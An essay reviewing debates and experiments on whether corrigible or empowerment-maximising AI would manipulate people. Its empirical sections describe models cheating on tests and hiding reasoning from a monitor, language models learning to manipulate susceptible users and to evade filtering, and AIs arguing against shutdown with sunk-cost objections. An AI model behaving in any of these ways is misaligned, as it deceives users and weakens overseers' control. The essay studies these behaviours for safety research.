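Jacob Cannell hopes that an AI won't need a detailed account of human values. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he uses "empowerment" to mean an agent's influence over the future, measured much as Klyubin and colleagues measured it. Knowledge, wealth and health help with nearly any long-term goal, so he expects any capable AI to learn to estimate its own empowerment. Its designers would make it altruistic by having it estimate and maximise other people's empowerment instead of its own. People value different things, but all of them would benefit from having more options.

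Cannell argues that most technical objections to this plan apply equally to a selfish AI that wants power. For example, a simple formula for empowerment might count a fortune in cryptocurrency as yours because some sequence of keystrokes would transfer it to you, even though you have no way to find that sequence. A selfish AI would need to correct this error to plan well, and an altruistic AI could use the same correction.

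Byrnes took Cannell to suggest that an AI would also work out what being free of manipulation means for itself, and could then apply that notion to people. Byrnes doubts that the notion would transfer. An AI that wants paperclips will resist any change to that goal, because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. It already knows exactly what it wants, whereas people are still finding out what they want in the long run. When people object to manipulation, they are partly objecting to how someone has interfered with that process. If the AI applied its own notion to Prince, it would protect his current goals from a philosophy lesson as firmly as from brainwashing.

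Cannell answered that this wasn't quite his proposal, and that the passage Byrnes criticised was about the mathematics of measuring empowerment. But he agreed that every approach to alignment is harder because human desires can change. Although he is among the strongest advocates of empowerment as a goal, he added that an AI maximising people's empowerment might find that manipulating them was the best way to increase their long-term potential, and compared this to the choices parents face with their children.

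Another reader gave a different reason to think an AI might already contain the right concept. A general intelligence probably solves a hard problem by dividing it into smaller ones. If the part working on one small problem could take over the parts working on the others, the whole system would soon stop functioning. Any capable AI must therefore have some method of keeping its parts from manipulating one another, and researchers might be able to find that method and use it to keep the AI from manipulating people. The reader admitted that this argument doesn't show what the method is.

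Byrnes doubts that minds have such separate parts. He thinks that someone drying a sweater for an evening out keeps the evening in mind, just as someone looking at one corner of a painting still sees it in the context of the whole. The reader pointed out that people do become absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Even if the argument from separate parts is right, it may not help with Prince. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, so a part has gone wrong if its influence on another part damages that goal. Cora and Prince share such a goal only if someone has already specified Prince's goals, including how they may change.

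### Leaving the line to human judgement

Some of Byrnes's readers thought that people could recognize manipulation well enough without a definition. One agreed that the problem has no exact solution, but suggested telling an obedient AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulation, and to report any borderline cases. An AI that liked pink ponies would have to tell its user that it kept describing futures in ways that made ponies look good. The user could then allow this or tell it to stop. In the hospital case, the assistant would have to tell Prince that it was choosing stories to change his vote, and he would probably object.

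A second reader replied that he didn't want an AI to choose the method that would produce the most ponies from among those he wouldn't recognise as manipulation. He expected the result to be severely manipulative, though he would never notice while it was happening. Even if Prince would recognise 99% of manipulative messages, an AI that considered 10,000 of them would still have about 100 to choose from that he wouldn't recognise. The AI could also steer him away from asking about its methods, or arrange for somebody less suspicious to ask.

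The first reader answered that this describes an AI that treats the instruction as an obstacle. An AI that really wanted to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to notice when it was violating it. That seems right, but then the protection comes mainly from the AI's motive. Prince's judgement specifies what the AI should avoid, and works only if the AI isn't looking for gaps in it.

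Byrnes also objects that the AI may gradually change people's judgement. If it aims to avoid whatever people currently consider manipulation, and its other goals give it a reason to shift their standards, each step could be acceptable by the standards people hold at the time. He can imagine the AI noticing this pattern and rejecting it because most people would object to it, but he isn't sure that it would.

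One way to prevent such drift is to rely on what a person thinks of a process before going through it. A reader suggested calling a change of opinion "legitimate" if it satisfies a version of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which for beliefs is:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r

P_now(A) is the probability Prince assigns to A today, and P_later(A) is the probability he will assign to it later. If he learned that he would later be 80% sure that higher taxes shorten waiting lists, he would be 80% sure now. The principle holds when he trusts the process that will change his mind, but fails if he expects to be drunk or deceived. The reader extended the idea to preferences. Many people refuse heroin even though they predict they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in preferences as legitimate.

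By this standard, the hospital campaign is illegitimate if Prince knows how the assistant chooses its stories and wouldn't trust opinions formed that way. If he doesn't know, he may trust those opinions completely, so the designer must decide how much he has to know. The reader conceded that a full account of legitimacy is probably as complex as human values. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a better word than "non-manipulative" for what people want from an AI, but it didn't give him the precise definition he was looking for.

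### Learning from uncontroversial examples

Harms would train an AI on conservative examples that nobody disputes, and Dai worries that these would mix several ideas of manipulation. The hospital case shows why careful selection may not remove the mixture. The table applies four of the definitions to two easy examples and to the assistant's campaign. It assumes that on reflection Prince would want to vote:

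| What the assistant does | Causes a false belief | Bypasses his reasoning | Moves him away from his reflective view | Would have differed if it led elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a fake emergency alert so that he panics and misses the vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the correct polling hours when he asks | No | No | No | No |
| Tells him true stories about waiting lists for a year | No | No | Depends on that view | Yes |

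All four definitions give the same answers for the first two examples, so an AI that learned only from cases like these could have learned any of the four, or some blend of them. Only cases like the third distinguish the definitions, and Harms leaves those out because people disagree about them.

Harms's safeguard is to train the AI to be passive outside familiar tasks. An AI that had learned to report polling hours wouldn't start choosing political news for Prince, so it wouldn't matter yet which definition of manipulation it had learned. This is an advantage over a formula, which applies everywhere from the start. But Harms also wants to relax the passivity gradually, and somebody would have to decide what to teach the AI about the hospital case before it could summarise the news.

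Those decisions would be an account of human values, though a limited one. The people labelling the examples would need to agree on how an AI may influence a voter, but not on whether taxes should rise. One of Byrnes's readers accepted that defining non-manipulation might be nearly as hard as aligning an AI in general. Harms's plan is more optimistic, since it needs only enough agreement for each new task. If one person labels the hospital campaign harmless because every story is true, and another labels it manipulative because of its motive, more examples with the same disagreement won't teach the AI whose judgment to follow.

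## What experiments with assistants and language models show

Harms's plan depends on what an AI would learn from examples of corrigible behaviour, which researchers could find out by training one. In October 2025, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "basically no empirical research on corrigibility has been done". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that there were no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing his proposal in practice. A year later, there appears to be no published experiment that trains a model only to be corrigible and then measures whether it manipulates people. Researchers have studied parts of the question separately, including whether models accept correction, what happens when an assistant tries to empower someone, and when models learn to influence their users.

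### Tests of accepting correction

The closest experiment to a direct test is in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which describes a way to convert an ordinary goal into one that accepts updates. The experimenters asked three language models to write code to pass a series of tests. They warned the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and, if it showed that they meant to cheat, shut them down before they could submit any code. The models cheated about 90% of the time, and the monitor, another language model, caught nearly every case. The monitor also judged whether the models were trying to disguise their reasoning, which would be a way of deceiving an overseer. The models behaved incorrigibly much less often when the experimenters told them to pursue the converted goal instead.

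This is encouraging, but the corrigible goal came from a prompt, not from training. The result shows that models can follow a description of such a goal, but not that they would keep to it if they had learned it in training. The monitor also had no lasting preferences that the models could have changed.

*OPIUM* (2026) describes a way to make models more corrigible by adjusting their internal activity as they run. It measures corrigibility with 80 multiple-choice questions, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the corrigible answer and to a neutral one. The models also received 320 malicious requests, because steering a model towards corrigibility can make it more willing to help with harmful tasks. A test for manipulation could likewise strengthen corrigibility and look for side effects, but the only side effect examined in this study was harmful compliance. Multiple-choice answers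 are also weak evidence of corrigibility. Harms distrusts what models report about their own corrigibility and would rather see what they do when someone tries to modify them.

Two benchmarks from October 2026 come closer to this. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) measures how far a single user instruction can move a model away from the action it would have preferred, across twelve models from six providers. *ShutdownMod* (2026) adds shutdown requests to records of existing tasks and developers' sessions, then evaluates how models respond at different points. Researchers can apply this method to new tasks as models improve, instead of relying on a fixed set of scenarios that might leak into training data.

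On both benchmarks, the model receives the correction regardless of what it has done. In real use, manipulation mostly happens while a person is still deciding whether to give an order. A model that had spent a year making an engineer dislike shutting things down would rarely receive a shutdown order, but it could still score well on either benchmark by complying with the orders in the test.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a scoring guide for this earlier stage. It covers cases where a user is thinking about shutting down, replacing or scaling back an AI system, either the model itself or another tool. A good response considers the decision on its merits and offers to help with the transition. A bad one uses practical-sounding objections to keep the system running, such as the money already spent on it or the knowledge the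 organisation would lose.

These responses may be hard to tell apart in a single conversation, because shutting down a system is sometimes a real mistake. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Harms imagined a spy in the server room who plans to tamper with an AI once it is off. An obedient AI would just shut down, but a corrigible one would warn its principal about the spy and then shut down. To distinguish warnings like this from resistance, researchers could give a model the same facts twice, once about itself and once about a rival product. If the model objects to the cost of retraining staff only when it is the one facing shutdown, the cost doesn't explain the objection.

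### Assistants that empower people

Researchers have been training assistants to increase people's empowerment since at least 2020, when Yuqing Du and colleagues tested the approach in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*. They used Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot tries to set a spacecraft down safely. Their assistant tried to keep the craft in positions where the pilot's controls could still lead to many different results, without needing to work out where the pilot wanted to land.

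When the assistant gave too much weight to empowerment, it prevented the craft from landing, because a craft on the ground has few places to go. Du and colleagues acknowledged that a similar problem could arise if someone wanted to reach a place inside a tunnel. The failure was easy to see because the pilot's goal was fixed. If the assistant could have made the pilot prefer hovering to landing, it would have kept the craft's options open and the pilot would have had no complaint. But the assistant had no way to change the pilot's preferences, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether it would do so.

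*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), by Vivek Myers and colleagues, introduced a way to estimate empowerment in more complex environments. Here too, the simulated people had goals that the assistant couldn't change.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, say that both of these projects used "effective empowerment", which measures how much information a person's actions carry about the states that follow. Unlike channel capacity, it depends on how the person actually behaves. With perfect servants, Alice's effective empowerment is about 0.57 bits if she orders one food at 90% of her meals and each of the other two at 5%. It is 0 if she always orders pizza and 1.58 bits if she orders all three equally often.

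An assistant that could change Alice's tastes would therefore gain by making her fickle. Harms found a similar incentive when he considered using her real values to measure power. None of these experiments could detect such an incentive, because the assistant had no influence over how people chose their goals.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) extends the approach to language models that help people write code. The assistant might write helper functions or the routine code that many programs need, so that the programmer's own decisions have more effect. In a simulation where another language model played the programmer, this method produced correct solutions on the first attempt more often.

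The programming problems came from a standard benchmark, which defined success. If the assistant had changed what the simulated programmer wanted to build, the change could have appeared only as a wrong answer. The assistant also had little opportunity to learn to influence anyone, because it trained on existing text rather than on people's reactions to its suggestions. An assistant that learned from long conversations would have more opportunity.

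*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* also reports a study with 18 people, who preferred the assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. Real programmers can change their minds about what they want, but a preference rating wouldn't show whether the assistant had caused the change. Someone who had come to want only the kind of program the assistant writes well would also rate it highly.

An assistant may also have a reason to control what people see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) proved that when neither the assistant nor the human may be able to see everything, the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with the human's observations, even if the human acts optimally. They also showed that human error can create an incentive to interfere, using the Boltzmann model, in which people usually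 choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value.

For example, suppose the train is always better for Prince than the bus, by 1 unit on half of days and by 9 units on the others. If Cora shows him the day's timetable, a standard version of the model predicts he will take the train only 73% of the time on the 1-unit days and nearly always on the 9-unit days. If she hides it, he knows only that the train is better by 5 units on average, so he takes it 99% of the time. Hiding the timetable reduces his average loss from mistakes by about three-quarters.

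Cora tells Prince nothing false and helps him get what he wants, but he no longer knows how close his decision is. An empowerment formula that counted his mistakes could reward her for this too. Emmons and colleagues found that one of the incentives they studied disappears if the human can communicate their preferences to the assistant. This might not help Prince, since Cora already knows he prefers the train.

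### Helping one person at another's expense

If the principal is a group, empowering one member could disempower another. Yang and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which an assistant serves a user who shares a space with a bystander.

The researchers simulate a user and a bystander on a small grid with walls and boxes. Each person walks towards a goal, and when they reach it, a new one appears on a random open square. The assistant learns to help the user, and its training gives no weight to the bystander. The researchers measure the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three moves, add it up over time, and compare the total with what it would be if the assistant acted at random. If the total is lower, the assistant has disempowered the bystander.

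The researchers compared assistants with four sets of abilities, using 100 random layouts for each. They trained some to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer where the user wanted to go and help them get there. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Empowers the user | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
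| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Adding the power to freeze the bystander for three steps made little difference to the assistants that maximised empowerment, but a large difference to those that inferred goals. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treat the bystander's movements as noise and freeze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment-maximising assistants already allow for this noise, because they assume that the bystander will move at random when they estimate the user's empowerment. If this explanation is right, how an assistant models other people can matter as much as whom it serves.

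Some assistants disempowered the bystander by not helping them. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because the user never had a goal in that corner.

The same could happen within a group of principals. Suppose several engineers have the authority to correct an AI, and it empowers whichever one is talking to it. It might rearrange the controls to suit that engineer and make it harder for the others to notice its mistakes or stop it. Nobody would have to intend this, and the engineer it was helping might not notice.

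Yang and colleagues tested a remedy in 110 layouts by training an assistant with the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment as its reward. The ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user scored significantly lower on reaching goals.

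A sum also allows the AI to trade one person's power for another's. Suppose it persuades one engineer to leave every decision to a colleague. If the engineer loses 5 units of power and the colleague gains 6, the total rises by 1. Weighting some people more heavily would change which trades raise the total, but Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

The experiment couldn't test persuasion, because both simulated people followed fixed rules. Their goals changed at random during each run. By moving boxes, the assistant could at most affect which squares were open when a new goal appeared, not how the people made decisions.

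### Learning to influence people

Other experiments have given models a reason to manipulate their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative or deceptive replies. The models reliably learned to produce such replies. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. A developer who looked at a small sample of conversations could easily have missed this. Williams and colleagues also added safety training and used other models to filter out bad replies, but in some settings this made the manipulation subtler.

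These results show that training can produce a manipulative strategy even when it isn't designed to, but they don't show that a corrigible agent would develop the same strategy, since its goal would be to keep people in control, not to please them. The experimenters had also made some users susceptible from the start, so the models only had to find those users, not make others susceptible.

Training for corrigibility could still create some of the same incentive. Harms suggests showing an AI recordings of a corrigible agent with its principal, asking it what the agent will do next, and rewarding the right answers. If people judge which answers are right and tend to rate flattering ones as more corrigible, the AI will learn partly to win their approval.

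Some newer studies measure manipulation in existing models without showing which part of their training caused it. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios across six environments, including negotiations and tasks for AI agents. It varied whether the instructions required honesty or permitted manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard the task was.

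A model that manipulated more than the others in one environment often didn't in another. The average correlation between the models' rankings in different environments was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Instructions and binding incentives affected manipulation most where a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, while difficulty affected it most where a model could gain by misrepresenting facts. This pattern appeared in five environments and was confirmed in a sixth.

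These results make it risky to judge a model from one kind of test. A model that is honest about its plans in a negotiation might still misreport its results when a task is too hard. The results also suggest that current models don't have a single, stable disposition to avoid manipulation. Harms could reply that none of these models had corrigibility as its only goal, so a model that did might behave more consistently.

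*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the US, the UK and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants made decisions with real stakes, so the researchers could observe changes in behaviour as well as belief. They measured a model's propensity to use manipulative techniques and its efficacy, meaning how much it influences people.

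A test of corrigibility would need to measure both efficacy and propensity. If it measured only efficacy, it would count an honest explanation of liver disease against Cora whenever the explanation persuaded Prince to drink less. A test of propensity alone could miss an assistant that gradually changed him through remarks that each seemed harmless.

### An experiment with changeable values

A more direct experiment would give an assistant a reason to increase its principal's power, the ability to change what the principal wants, and a harmless alternative. Researchers could use a simulated Alice whose tastes they can read at any time. Suppose she orders the wrong food at 20% of her meals. The assistant can give her a clearer menu, which prevents a tenth of these mistakes, or have conversations with her that prevent more mistakes but change her tastes. The researchers would vary how many mistakes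 the conversations prevent and record when the assistant chooses talking to her over giving her the menu.

An agent that maximises only Alice's power, by Harms's original measure, will change her tastes whenever that prevents more mistakes than the menu does. With a value-similarity factor of 0.5, it will change them only if that prevents more than twice as many mistakes as the menu does. An agent that refuses to trade her values for power will never change her tastes.

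Training a simple agent on these formulas would show whether it discovers the incentive, but we can already calculate the best choice. Teaching a language model to be corrigible without a formula would be more informative. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested cutting down the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its AI until it covered only corrigibility. For this experiment, researchers would also remove anything about influencing a principal's values, leaving material on honesty, obedience, reporting flaws and accepting shutdown.

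If the trained model left Alice's tastes alone, that would be some evidence that non-manipulation follows from the other parts of corrigibility. But the model might have left them alone because it had learned from ordinary text that people disapprove of brainwashing. To check, the researchers would need to train copies of the same model for other goals, such as obedience or user approval, and compare their behaviour. If all the copies left Alice's tastes alone, the corrigibility training wouldn't explain the result.

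The researchers could also change the conditions to find out why the model holds back:

| Change in conditions | What it would suggest if the model then changes Alice's tastes |
|---|---|
| Changing her tastes prevents far more mistakes | It trades her values against her power |
| The effects become predictable and easy to reverse | It had held back out of caution |
| Alice wouldn't mind the change but hasn't asked for it | It had held back because she would object |
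| Alice asks for the change | It respects her decisions about her own values |

Cora would refuse in the first three cases and agree in the fourth. A model that behaved this way would support Harms's view better than one that refused in all four, since a blanket rule against changing values could also produce four refusals.

The researchers could test whether corrigibility needs to be the only goal by giving some copies a weak second goal, such as selling more pizza. Harms expects a second goal to create pressure against corrigibility, but says it is an open question whether that pressure would overcome a nearly corrigible model's willingness to accept correction. If even a slight interest in selling pizza made the model much more likely to change Alice's tastes, small errors in training would be dangerous.

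The test should include slow influence as well as obvious interventions. In one version, the assistant could change Alice's tastes only a little each day. The researchers would compare its effect on her with that of an assistant that had similar conversations with her but gained nothing from changing her tastes. If Alice changed just as much with both, the change might be accidental. The variation that Zaman and colleagues found is a reason to repeat the experiment in other settings, such as one where an engineer is deciding whether to replace the assistant. The scoring guide from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* would be useful there.

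The main weakness of this experiment is that Alice is simulated. Her designers would decide how easily conversations could change her, and a model that recognised the simulation might behave differently with a real person. Volunteers could consent to a version that involved only minor preferences, such as their taste in music, and receive a full explanation afterwards. But this wouldn't show how a model would treat someone's deepest values, or what a much more capable model would do.

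Harms has said he would take it as evidence against his proposal if models started behaving badly towards people as they became more corrigible. A model that accepted every correction but remade Alice would be an example. A good result would be harder to interpret, especially if developers had repeatedly adjusted the model until it passed. Harms compares this problem to an engine that stops making a worrying noise after a repair, although the fault may still be there. Developers could guard against this by keeping some versions of the experiment out of training, but the safeguard would fail if they also used the results from those versions to adjust the model.
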